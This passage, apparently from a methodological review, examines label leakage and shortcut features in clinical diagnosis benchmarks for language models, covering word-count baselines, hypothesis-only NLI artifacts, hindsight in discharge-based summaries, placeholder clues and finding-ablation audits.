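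### Shallow baselines

A shallow baseline measures how much of a task a program can do without representing how the findings relate to each other. The usual text baseline counts the words and short phrases in each case, gives less weight to those that are common across cases (TF-IDF), and fits a weight for each word or phrase for each diagnosis. This discards most negations, all timing, and any word order beyond the short phrases.

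In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, Ahmed (2026) ran this comparison on Symptom2Disease, a public set of 1,200 first-person symptom descriptions that cover 24 conditions and average about 31 words. The larger model, Clef-Flash, has 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It is built on a language model but scores a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Ahmed fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 960 descriptions and tested it on the other 240.

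Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 65.00% to 95.42% (229 of the 240 cases). A logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, both using word counts and trained on the same 960 cases, each got 237 right (98.75%). They took less than a thousandth of a second per case on a laptop.

The gap of eight cases is small, and Ahmed could not run a paired significance test because the fine-tuned model's individual answers had not been saved. However, the design favoured the fine-tuned model, because Ahmed chose which version to keep by its accuracy on the test cases, an advantage the word-count classifiers did not have. At the very least, 95% accuracy on this dataset is not evidence that a model can do anything word counting cannot.

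The result doesn't show that the large model counts words. Ahmed separately tested which clues the model relied on by deleting one clause at a time from four descriptions written for the purpose. In the psoriasis example, deleting "dry silvery scales peeling off" lowered the model's probability for psoriasis from above 99.99% to 0.12%, and it switched to impetigo with 99.59% confidence. Deleting any other clause made almost no difference. The diagnosis therefore depended on a single clue, though silvery scales are a good medical reason to diagnose psoriasis. The model's near-certainty about impetigo is harder to defend, because the remaining text described only an itchy, cracked rash that sometimes bled.

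In the malaria example, by contrast, deleting any one of the four clauses (chills, fever, sweating and a two-day cycle) changed the probability by at most 0.02 percentage points, so the other three were still enough to identify malaria. Four invented descriptions can't show which pattern is typical of the dataset, and no clinician reviewed them.

### Partial-input baselines and MedNLI

A partial-input baseline tests whether a classifier can do the task without the information that is supposed to matter. The depression classifiers that received only the interviewer's prompts were partial-input baselines. For a diagnostic task, a researcher might supply only the patient's age and sex, or only the medication list.

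The method became well known through natural language inference. In this task a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the premise. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing.

*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) introduced MedNLI, a medical dataset for natural language inference. Its premises come from the medical histories of intensive care patients, and for each one a physician wrote three hypotheses, one per label. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 61.9, compared with 33.3 for guessing, so the hypotheses partly gave away the label even though physicians wrote them. The same classifier scored 67.0 and 53.9 on two general-purpose datasets.

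Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, looked for the words responsible. Their own simple classifier labelled 62.6% of the test hypotheses correctly without seeing a premise. To find the giveaway words, they used pointwise mutual information, which takes the ratio inside the mutual information formula for one word and one label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

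Rare words can score very high on this measure by chance. Herlihy and Rudinger therefore added 50 to every count and ignored words that appeared fewer than five times.

The lists reflect how busy physicians write such sentences. To write a false statement, they often declared the patient healthy, as in "normal creatinine" or "no history of falls". Of the sentence pairs that fit this "everything is fine" pattern, 83.8% were labeled "false". For a possibly true statement, they added a common condition or habit, such as obesity or smoking. For a true one, they restated the premise in more general terms, for example by replacing the name of an antibiotic with the word "antibiotic".

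Some of this is real medical knowledge, but it is about intensive care patients as a group, and the task is supposed to test what follows from one patient's history. Normal findings are less common in intensive care, so a reader who knew only where the patients came from could reasonably doubt a claim of normal creatinine.

Deleting the word "normal" from MedNLI would ruin many of its sentences, so Herlihy and Rudinger removed cases instead of features. They used an algorithm called AFLite. In each round, it trains 64 logistic regressions on different random parts of the data and tests each one on the cases left out of its training data. It removes up to 500 of the cases that these classifiers label correctly more than 75% of the time. The algorithm stops when too few easy cases remain or the dataset has shrunk to a set size. The remaining cases form the "difficult" subset.

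On the difficult test cases, the hypothesis-only classifier's score fell from 0.63 to 0.40, close to the 0.37 from always choosing the most common label. The score of a version given both the premise and the hypothesis fell from 0.51 to 0.40. Its initial score was already lower than the hypothesis-only classifier's, so it evidently could not use the premise.

These falls are partly due to how AFLite selects cases. It keeps the ones that simple classifiers get wrong, so another simple classifier will almost inevitably do badly on them. The split is more informative for a stronger model. If a large language model scored equally well on the easy and difficult subsets, it would be hard to argue that it depended on the giveaway words.

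### Reviewing the strongest features

Once the scores and baselines have produced a shortlist, clinicians need to work out how each feature got into the record. In the invented dataset, they would remove the drug because doctors prescribe it after making the diagnosis, and the phrase "known case of" because it states the answer. They would keep fatigue and mark any pathognomonic sign separately, since whether to delete it depends on the purpose of the test.

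The monitoring blood test is the hardest of the four to catch because it looks like an ordinary laboratory result, and only someone who knows that doctors order it for people on the drug would recognise it as a proxy. Correlation can help to find such features. The kidney disease review treats a feature as a full proxy if its correlation with a diagnostic marker is at least 0.85 in either direction. If 80 of the 86 people who had the blood test were also on the drug, the correlation between the two would be 0.82, so this rule would not flag the blood test.

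The review justifies that cut-off incorrectly. It says that a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a variance inflation factor (a measure of redundancy between features) above 6.7, but the formula it gives, $1/(1-r^2)$, yields 3.6 when $r = 0.85$. A value of 6.7 would require a correlation of about 0.92. The cut-off may still be a useful convention, but it has no special statistical basis.

Reviewers should decide which features to remove before they see how each removal affects the model's scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep a feature because the scores look better with it, or to remove one because the drop in scores makes the result more striking.

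### Deleting features from text

Removing a giveaway feature from a table means dropping a column, but in text, researchers have to choose how much to remove around it. They have tried removing whole posts, whole sections, phrases and single words.

In *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017) selected 9,210 Reddit users who had written that they had been diagnosed with depression, and 107,274 control users. To keep depressed people out of the control group, they excluded anyone who had ever posted in a mental health forum or used a term related to depression or mental health. As a result, a single use of the word "depression" would have identified a diagnosed user, so they deleted every post by a diagnosed user that contained a depression term or came from a mental health forum.

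They also matched each diagnosed user with 12 controls who were active in similar forums and had written a similar number of posts. Without this step, a classifier might have learned to identify depressed users by which forums they visit or how much they write.

After the deletions, a word-count classifier reached an F1 of 0.42 for the diagnosed users, and the best simple baseline reached 0.49. A neural network that read up to 1,500 posts per user reached 0.65. So the filtered task was neither trivial nor impossible. Some of the network's lead may come from where each classifier set its threshold for flagging users, since the word-count classifier was right about 72% of the users it flagged but found only 29% of the diagnosed ones. All the scores come from the filtered posts, so they don't show how much the deleted posts would have helped the classifiers.

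Hospital discharge notes usually state the diagnosis under a heading near the end, so researchers can cut the notes off before it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* for 13,645 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, where the task was to assign each stay to one of seven diagnostic categories. They removed sections such as the discharge diagnosis and final impression, and kept the patient's complaint, history, examination, test results and a summary of the hospital course. They then fed this text, along with lists of drugs and laboratory results, into a language model and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal representations.

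After truncation, Liu and colleagues still found about 93,000 words that reveal the diagnosis, such as "sepsis" or "heart failure", across 96.5% of the stays. They masked these words and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was 92.18%, compared with 91.79% before, on a measure that also counts two kinds of closely related diagnosis as correct.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their classifier does not depend on explicit mentions of the diagnosis. Their result supports that narrow claim, but the classifier may still depend on other giveaways. The drug lists covered the whole hospital stay, so they could include treatment for the diagnosis. The masks may also have served as clues, a problem that Zhu and colleagues found in their own data. Liu and colleagues say that their precautions reduce leakage but do not eliminate it, and that the task is best understood as help with coding at discharge.

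Another result suggests that the task needs little inference. The language model processes text in 62 successive layers, and a classifier trained on the output of the second layer, when the model has done little to relate the words to one another, was already 88.42% accurate. The other 60 layers added about three percentage points.

Some newer benchmarks use a language model to find these features. In *VeriDx* (2026), a model reads each patient's initial presentation and quotes any phrase that directly states the final diagnosis, so that the researchers can remove it. This can catch wordings that a keyword list would miss. But the instruction covers only explicit statements, so the name of a drug that implies the diagnosis, such as riluzole for ALS, would stay in the text.

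### Rerunning the baselines

In the invented dataset, the best one-feature rule uses the drug and is 94% accurate. With the drug deleted, the best rule uses the blood test and is still 87% accurate. Deleting the test as well lowers the accuracy to 60%. If the researchers had deleted only the drug, they would have tested their model on a task that was still nearly trivial.

It is sensible to stop removing features once reviewers can explain each remaining strong feature as a medical sign that was available in time, even if a simple classifier still does fairly well. Deleting features until every baseline was at chance would also remove symptoms such as fatigue, and eventually every trace of the disease. No model could then do well on the dataset, whether it reasoned or matched patterns.

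Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, removed features in stages instead of choosing a single stopping point. They used a US telephone survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had ever been told they had had a heart attack, and assigned the features to tiers before fitting any model. They then trained ten kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to large pretrained models for tabular data. The table shows the range of scores across all ten.

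| Features available | Number | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.8905–0.8933 | 0.412–0.429 |
| Without diagnosed angina or coronary disease, and without chest CT scan | 37 | 0.8395–0.8440 | 0.255–0.266 |
| Also without previous stroke | 36 | 0.8309–0.8362 | 0.233–0.243 |
| Only items that people can report without a clinician's input | 15 | 0.8178–0.8225 | 0.210–0.219 |

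Removing two of the 39 features lowered every classifier's AUROC by about 0.05, whereas the choice of classifier changed it by less than 0.005 at that stage. Logistic regression did almost as well as the best model throughout. The high scores that earlier studies reported on this survey therefore came mostly from the features rather than the sophistication of the models.

The same deletion looks much more serious in the last column, where removing the two features cut the precision–recall score by more than a third. The precision–recall curve shows what fraction of the people flagged by a classifier really had the condition as it flags more people, and guessing would score 0.057 here. When few people have the condition, AUROC can change only a little even though the predictions become much more or less useful.

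Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute all of it to leakage. Doctors often diagnose angina after a heart attack, but it can also appear years earlier, as a real warning sign. The survey asks only whether people have ever had each condition, not which came first, so nobody can set a decision time or tell the two cases apart. The same goes for stroke, which shares many causes with heart attacks.

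### Reporting scores before and after

A before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of leakage only if nothing else changes. For classifiers trained on the dataset, Korkmaz recommends using the same training and test split for both versions, repeating the comparison at least 20 times, and reporting the average difference with its uncertainty. In a demonstration on gene-activity data, 20 paired repeats gave an average AUC of 0.791 with leakage and 0.611 without it, a difference of 0.180 (95% interval 0.172 to 0.186).

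Researchers also need to retrain the classifier after the deletion. A classifier that learned to rely on the drug may fail without it because it did not learn to use the other features, whereas a retrained classifier shows how well the remaining features predict the answer. A general-purpose language model that answers without training on the dataset needs no retraining, so researchers give the same model both versions of each case.

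In *Language Models as Semantic Teachers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model of heart and lung sounds using written reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated the reports from information about each recording, often including the diagnosis. They then had the reports rewritten without words that revealed the label, retrained the model and reported both scores for each of the 18 tasks. AUROC fell most in detecting COVID-19 from coughs, from 0.887 to 0.878. It had been 0.552 on that task before any training on reports, so nearly all of the improvement remained.

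Their examples show that the two sets of reports differed in more than the label words. One new report omits the wheezes described in the original, and another adds that the patient has diarrhoea and does not wear a mask. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of removing the labels with that of rewriting the text. Deleting the label words from the original reports would have isolated the effect of the labels better, but left gaps in the text.

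Individual answers are the most useful record when a language model is tested on the same cases twice. Suppose a model's accuracy on 200 cases falls from 90% to 84% after a deletion. That could mean that 12 correct answers became wrong, or that 30 became wrong and 18 wrong ones became right. The second pattern would suggest that the deletion affected many more answers than the drop in accuracy implies. A paired test such as McNemar's, which Liu and colleagues used, compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right.

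## What remains in clinical text after the diagnosis is deleted

A before-and-after comparison measures only the effect of what researchers thought to delete, which in clinical text is often just the name of the disease. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for models that order tests before they diagnose. A language model used hospital records, including the discharge note, to summarise each patient's state before arrival. The researchers then used a second prompt to check whether each summary directly contained the name of the diagnosis, and discarded those that did. In *LatentDx* (2026), a rare-disease study, GPT-5.5 wrote patient narratives from lists of symptoms without receiving the disease name, and the researchers still screened the text for explicit labels.

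Filtering out the name of a diagnosis leaves in the details chosen by a writer who already knew it. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient. The arrival record might describe a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a history of hypertension and osteoarthritis. A summary based on the discharge record might describe two days of black, tarry stools, lightheadedness on standing, and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. The summary passes the filter because it never names gastrointestinal bleeding, but its details make that diagnosis much easier.

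### Four versions of the same admission

To measure how much easier such text makes diagnosis, Zhu and colleagues ran an audit called HINDAUDIT on 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. The admissions covered 50 common diagnostic categories. The researchers left out injuries, mental disorders and patients whose diagnosis seemed to be known before they arrived. They then compared four versions of each case:

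- A benchmark-style summary. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote it from the discharge record using the instruction from Qiu and colleagues, which asks only for information from before the hospital visit and forbids any hint of the diagnosis. The researchers kept only summaries that passed the name filter.
- The discharge history, meaning everything in the discharge summary before the physical examination.
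- A reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival. It contains the patient's sex, the triage record (chief complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency), and the allergies, past medical history and family history from the discharge summary.
- Sex and chief complaint alone.

The reconstruction is the reference because staff fill in the triage record before the hospital investigates the patient, so later findings cannot influence it. The reconstruction leaves out the "history of present illness", the account of how the current problem developed, because in MIMIC-IV that account comes from the discharge summary.

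The filter rejected 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, which the instruction had forbidden, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. Some of these words may be legitimate, such as "chronic kidney disease" when the patient already knew about the condition.

Four language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4) each read one version at a time and ranked the 50 categories. The table shows the percentage of first choices that were correct. The last column is for a word-count classifier that the researchers trained separately on each version.

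| Version of the case | Four models | Four models, diagnosis names deleted | Four models, held-out patients | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 48.1 |
| Discharge history | 45.3 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 55.1 |
| Triage reconstruction | 25.4 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 33.1 |
| Sex and chief complaint | 25.2 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 35.0 |

On the 1,053 test cases, the models scored about 14 percentage points higher with the summary than with the triage reconstruction, and about 20 points higher with the discharge history. Deleting the diagnosis names lowered every score by 3 to 5 points but barely changed either gap, so the names don't explain why the summaries and histories were so much easier.

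The word-count classifier had about 22,000 training cases and the language models had none, so its higher scores are weak evidence about which is better at diagnosis. But its scores show the same gaps, so a program can use the extra information without relating the findings to one another. In a separate comparison, a word-count classifier identified the diagnosis from the discharge history in 55.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for a classifier that read all the real examination results.

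### Replication, format and prompt

Zhu and colleagues found the gap while exploring their data, after their planned tests of a different idea had failed. Such findings often disappear on new data, so the researchers set a rule before repeating the analysis on 1,091 patients whom no language model had yet diagnosed. Both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide, and they were 11.1 and 18.1 points. The replication makes a chance finding unlikely, but these patients came from the same hospital and selection process, so it doesn't show that the gaps would appear in other hospitals' records.

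The triage reconstruction is formatted like a form and the summary is a narrative, so the models may have done better on the summary because it was prose. To test this, the researchers had Qwen2.5-14B rewrite the reconstruction as a narrative, using the same instruction as for the summaries. Across five models (the original four plus Meta's Llama-3.1-8B), this raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the summary still led by 13.2 points. The rewritten text still contained less information than the summary because the control was designed to change only the format.

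The size of the gap depends on the prompt. With a differently worded prompt, the summary's advantage for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 14.9 to 10.0 points, and the discharge history's fell from 20.7 to 7.1. The finding that retrospective text helps is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much it helps. The researchers kept the patient records on their own server, so they tested only small, open models well behind the current frontier. A stronger model might get more out of the triage record, or more out of the clues in the summary.

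### Agents that order their own tests

Letting models request examinations did not fully make up for a sparse starting text. Zhu and colleagues let six models request up to eight examinations, such as blood tests, the first imaging report and the physical examination, and gave them the real results. Average accuracy was 30.7% when the models started from the triage reconstruction, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history.

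The six models ranked almost the same on the reconstruction and the summary. Only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B swapped places, and they were close on both. A benchmark built from summaries may therefore still show which of two models is better, at least when they differ clearly, while greatly overstating how often either would be right in clinical practice.

Five of these models had also diagnosed the same cases without ordering any examinations. With examinations, they averaged about 5 points higher when they started from the reconstruction and about 2 points lower when they started from the summary. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts, but it suggests that examinations added little to the summary, which is a serious flaw in a benchmark meant to test whether a model orders the right examinations.

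The rest of the retrospective record may matter more than the diagnosis, although benchmark builders have worried more about simulators that know the diagnosis, such as the gatekeeper of Nori and colleagues. Telling a simulator the diagnosis made its laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing to a classifier trained on real ones. A 32-billion-parameter simulator given the full history and the diagnosis replaced 61% of the normal results that were unusual for the patient's disease with typical abnormal ones, compared with 39% when it knew only the patient's sex and chief complaint. In 175 cases of diseases usually diagnosed by laboratory tests, one agent included the correct diagnosis in its top five 8 points more often with these simulated results than with the real ones. This result is tentative because the researchers chose the subset after the main test had found nothing.

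### The words that carry the signal

The word-count classifier also shows which words point to each diagnosis. "Melena" (black stools containing digested blood) was among the most heavily weighted words for gastrointestinal haemorrhage. "Flatus" was among those for intestinal obstruction, because doctors ask patients with a suspected blockage whether they are still passing gas. Others included "orthopnea" (breathlessness when lying flat) for heart failure, "aphasia" (loss of language) for stroke, and the abbreviations "pe" and "dvt" for clots in the lung and leg.

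A longer list of names could catch the abbreviations, but it could not reasonably include "melena", which is a symptom of the disease rather than a name for it. Melena is a good reason to suspect bleeding, so deleting the word would remove part of the evidence the model is supposed to weigh.

The signal also doesn't depend on a few words. Zhu and colleagues deleted whole classes of words from the summaries and retrained the classifier each time. Removing any one class (words for the diagnosis, investigations, treatments, hospital course or past history) changed its accuracy by less than one point. With all five classes removed, it still identified 49.9% of the diagnoses, compared with 35.8% from the chief complaint.

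The summary helped most with diagnoses that doctors usually confirm by imaging or a procedure. The four models gained 48 points on intestinal obstruction and 34 on stroke caused by a blocked artery. They gained nothing on categories such as headache, or nausea and vomiting, where the chief complaint is already the label. Each category had only 10 to 31 cases, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the pattern makes sense because "abdominal pain" at triage fits dozens of diseases, and a sentence about vomiting and not passing gas excludes most of them.

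### Placeholders as clues

Researchers who remove diagnosis names often replace them with a neutral placeholder to keep the sentence readable. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the summaries became easier to classify. The word-count classifier's accuracy was 49.1% on the original summaries, 52.5% on those with placeholders, and 49.5% when the names were deleted without being replaced. Discharge histories showed the same pattern, with 55.9% accuracy on the originals, 57.4% with placeholders, and 55.8% after deletion.

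This is probably because the placeholders show how often and where the writer named the diagnosis. If writers usually name heart failure twice in summaries of it but rarely name a diagnosis in summaries of chest pain, two placeholders are evidence of heart failure. This could also explain why masking slightly raised the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' classifier of hospital stays.

Using placeholders instead of deletion made little difference to language models that answered without training, since they had no labelled examples to teach them what the placeholders meant. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between summary and reconstruction was 14.4 points with placeholders and 14.8 with deletion. The risk is greatest with trained classifiers, including shallow baselines, because they can learn what a placeholder means and so make a successful removal look like a failure.

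### How much of the gap is hindsight

A doctor who met the woman with weakness would ask about her stools and her medicines, and she might well mention both. In that case, the summary contains nothing that was unavailable on arrival. MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so nobody can check. If $A$ is the accuracy from a given text, the gap has two parts:

$$A_{\text{summary}} - A_{\text{triage}} = (A_{\text{summary}} - A_{\text{bedside}}) + (A_{\text{bedside}} - A_{\text{triage}})$$

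Here $A_{\text{bedside}}$ is the accuracy a model would reach from a full history taken on arrival. The first bracket is the part of the gap due to hindsight, and the second is the part due to information a doctor could have learned by asking. Only their sum is known. A fuller history should not make diagnosis harder, so the second bracket is presumably zero or more, and Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the whole gap as an upper bound on hindsight. The reconstruction also omits the patient's medication list and social history, which widens the gap for reasons unrelated to hindsight.

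The reconstruction could be biased in the other direction, because its past medical history comes from the discharge summary and could contain some hindsight too. This can't matter much here, since the models did no better with the reconstruction than with the chief complaint alone.

Even if every fact in a summary was available on arrival, someone still had to select it. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) measured how much that selection helps, using 181 cases that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could diagnose from the complete record. In one condition, the model requested facts without knowing what they would show. In the other, it read the complete case without the diagnosis, then selected the most useful facts. A fresh copy of the model made the diagnosis from those facts alone. Accuracy was 33.1% when the model made three requests, which produced about two distinct facts per case, and 63.0%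 when it selected the same number of facts in hindsight.

These facts could include test results, so the 30-point difference doesn't carry over to summaries of what happened before arrival. But it shows that choosing which facts to present can make a case much easier to diagnose, even when the selector, unlike most writers of discharge summaries, has not been told the diagnosis.

### Treatments and published case reports

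Treatments can also reveal a diagnosis after its name is deleted. Zhu and colleagues cite *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which showed that language models infer rare diseases from treatments mentioned in the clinical narrative, much as a reader could infer ALS from riluzole.

In the emergency admissions, by contrast, deleting treatment words made almost no difference. The summaries were supposed to leave treatments out, and the treatments for common emergencies are also less specific. Antibiotics and fluids are used for many diseases, while some drugs for rare diseases are used for only one. A filter that works on one set of diagnoses may therefore fail on another.

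In rare-disease diagnosis, a system can also get the answer from outside the case. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studies programs that compare a patient's coded symptoms with disease profiles in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public catalogue of symptoms and diseases. The test patients come from published case reports that the catalogue's curators also use to extend the profiles, so a program can match a patient against a profile that includes that patient's own symptoms.

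The researchers tested 991 patients from 154 publications, using versions of the catalogue from before and after it cited each report. They scored the programs by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct disease comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. The main program's score rose from 0.26 to 0.84 once the catalogue cited the report. It fell to 0.05 when the researchers took the later version and removed every entry citing the report.

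The last figure is lower than the first partly because rival diseases had gained entries in the meantime, and partly because the removal also deleted facts that other publications supported. It therefore understates what the program could do without the report. General growth in the catalogue doesn't explain the rise, because a control comparison with unrelated papers from the same period gave a gain of only 0.002. These programs are not language models, but a language model could have the same advantage if it can search the medical literature or was trained on the case report.

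### Building cases from what was known on arrival

Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders write cases from information staff documented at presentation, or at least report a score from such information next to the main one. Readers would then see 25.4% beside 39.7% and could judge how much the retrospective text contributed. Doctors' unrevised admission notes would be a better source than triage forms because they include the history the forms lack.

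Builders can also show a model each case in stages. *VeriDx* divides each of its 188 respiratory cases into the initial presentation, the first examination results and the later confirmatory evidence, and the model sees only what was available at each stage. But if someone wrote the first stage after the diagnosis was known, they may still have chosen details that fit it.

Any filter that removes diagnosis names should itself be tested. Researchers can train a word-count classifier on the filtered text and compare it with one trained on the chief complaint. They should delete names without leaving placeholders, and compare the classifiers' accuracy rather than the raw probabilities they assign to the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues made the mistake of comparing probabilities in a planned test. The classifier trained on the summaries was 13.4 points more accurate, but it was underconfident,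 so the average probability differed by only 0.002 between the two texts.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend three restrictions when testing systems that consult outside knowledge. The training data should not include test patients, the knowledge base should exclude evidence from those patients' case reports, and a test of historical performance should use only what was known at the time of the decision. Whether the third restriction applies depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, since a tool for today's clinics can properly draw on current medical knowledge.

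## Withholding findings to see what a diagnosis depends on

Researchers can also withhold findings that a model is supposed to use. In this test, called ablation, they give an already trained model a case with some of the evidence missing and record whether its answer or confidence changes. For the man with the weak hand, they might delete the mention of his wasted tongue and see whether the model still diagnoses ALS.

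### Removing one finding at a time

The simplest test removes one finding, restores it and removes the next. Ahmed did this with four invented descriptions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) did it with 100 MedQA questions and three models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model first answered the question and explained its answer step by step. The researchers then replaced each item of the question that the explanation had used with "REDACTED", one at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Accuracy started at 92%, 86% and 89%, and fell by between 1 and 5 percentage points.

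Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the explanations often did not reflect what drove the answers. However, exam questions usually contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and a model that weighs them all can keep its answer when one is removed, as a doctor would. This happened with Ahmed's malaria description. A model that had memorised the question would also keep its answer, so removing findings one at a time can't distinguish memorisation from weighing the findings.

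The researchers also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. This compares the share of wrong answers that were corrected with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 started with only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Even if a large share of the 8 were corrected, removals could still harm more answers than they improved, and average accuracy did fall for all three models.

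### The evidence-use audit

Researchers have to remove findings in sets to learn what they contribute together. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) split each case into evidence units, short facts such as a symptom, a risk factor, a test result or a statement that a symptom is absent. They selected eight units per case from DDXPlus, the simulated dataset, and six per case from two collections of narrative cases, CupCase and MedCase. They then showed the model every combination of those units, so a case with eight units took $2^8 = 256$ prompts. Each prompt had the same lettered list of candidate diagnoses and asked for one letter.

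The researchers recorded the probability of every letter, so they could detect changes too small to alter the answer. Let $s_T(c)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the letter for diagnosis $c$ when it sees only the set of units $T$. The margin of a diagnosis $d$ is its lead over its closest rival:

$$v_d(T) = s_T(d) - \max_{c \neq d} s_T(c)$$

A positive margin means $d$ is the model's first choice. With a margin of 2, the model gives $d$ about 7.4 times the probability of the next diagnosis.

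The interaction of a set of units $S$ is the part of the change in the margin that appears only when all of them are present:

$$I_d(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_d(T)$$

Here $|S|$ and $|T|$ are the numbers of units in each set. For a single finding, the formula gives the margin with the finding minus the margin without it. For two findings $a$ and $b$, it becomes:

$$I_d(\{a,b\}) = v_d(\{a,b\}) - v_d(\{a\}) - v_d(\{b\}) + v_d(\varnothing)$$

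Suppose a model considers ALS in a patient with two notable findings, and gives these invented margins:

| Findings shown | Margin for ALS | Rise over neither |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | |
| Wasted tongue | −1 | 1 |
| Stiff leg with brisk reflexes | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

If the two findings' effects were additive, together they would raise the margin by 1.5. They raise it by 4, so the interaction is 2.5. An interaction makes medical sense because each finding points to only one of the two kinds of nerve damage in ALS.

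Interactions can also be negative. If either finding alone raised the margin by 4, and both together also raised it by 4, the interaction would be −4. Removing either finding from the complete case would then leave the margin unchanged, even though the diagnosis depends on having at least one of them. Someone who removed only one finding at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The formula uses only subsets of $S$, so it measures an interaction among three units while the other five selected units are hidden. An interaction that is strong in that sparse case may have little effect in the complete case.

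### Which interactions made medical sense

Liao and colleagues tested five small open models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of complete cases that each model diagnosed correctly.

| Model | DDXPlus (500 cases) | CupCase (200) | MedCase (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | 87.0 | 40.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 74.0 | 87.5 | 55.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.0 | 70.5 | 43.5 |
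| BioMistral-7B | 54.6 | 80.0 | 44.5 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 73.4 | 77.0 | 49.0 |

A finding can support one diagnosis and count against another, so a strong or negative interaction is not necessarily a mistake. Evidence of pneumonia, for example, should lower the margin for asthma. The researchers therefore sorted the interactions using rules based on what each finding means for the diagnosis. On DDXPlus, 41.9% of the total interaction strength came from findings that plausibly supported the correct diagnosis, and 47.1% came from conflict between evidence for different diagnoses. Only 2.2% fell into a suspicious category, in which the stated absence of a finding helped raise the margin for a diagnosis.

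Five medically trained reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model had produced them or how the rules had sorted them. They agreed unanimously on 77% of the items and settled the rest afterwards. They accepted 111 as valid, called 8 questionable and rejected 11 as invalid or shortcut-like. The rules had classed all 11 rejected items as suspicious, along with nine that the reviewers did not reject. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious items, so 11 out of 130 doesn't show how common such faults are.

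In some of the rejected interactions, "no recent travel" helped raise the margin for allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or Guillain–Barré syndrome (a nerve disease). The reviewers, who could see the list of candidate diagnoses, found no good reason for this effect. It could be legitimate if one of the candidates were an infection caught abroad, because the margin measures a diagnosis's lead over its rivals.

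Testing findings one at a time caught none of the 11 invalid interactions, and testing singles and pairs caught 4. This is partly by construction, because the 11 came from a search of sets of up to three findings, and a list of single findings cannot contain a pair or a triple. Still, someone who tested only single findings would have missed these faults. The comparison can't show how many more a search of larger sets would find. The number of prompts per case also rises quickly, from 9 for single findings to 37 with pairs and 93 with triples.

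### Hidden findings and stated absences

Hiding a finding is different from stating that it is absent. Suppose that 80% of patients with a heart attack have chest pain, compared with 20% of the other patients in a clinic. By the odds formula, "chest pain" multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 4, and "no chest pain" divides them by 4. If an experimenter deletes the line about chest pain, the odds should depend only on the rest of the case. Deleting "no chest pain" should therefore make a heart attack somewhat more likely, but much less than changing it to "chest pain" would.

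Doctors often leave out symptoms that the patient doesn't have, so a model could reasonably take a deleted finding as weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it. Liao and colleagues tested this by repeating the audit on 200 DDXPlus cases with each hidden finding marked "not specified" instead of deleted. The number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral and from 0.61 to 0.14 for OpenBioLLM, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen. For the first two models, most of the apparent faults seem to have depended on how the researchers hid the findings. The new wording also gives the model some information, because it reveals that the field exists.

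Models can also fail to detect missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models on comparing consultation notes with their transcripts. The models could verify what a note contained but were close to chance at detecting what it left out. The paper's proposed explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the model to check. Diagnosis is a different task, but a model with the same weakness might stay just as confident when an important finding is withheld.

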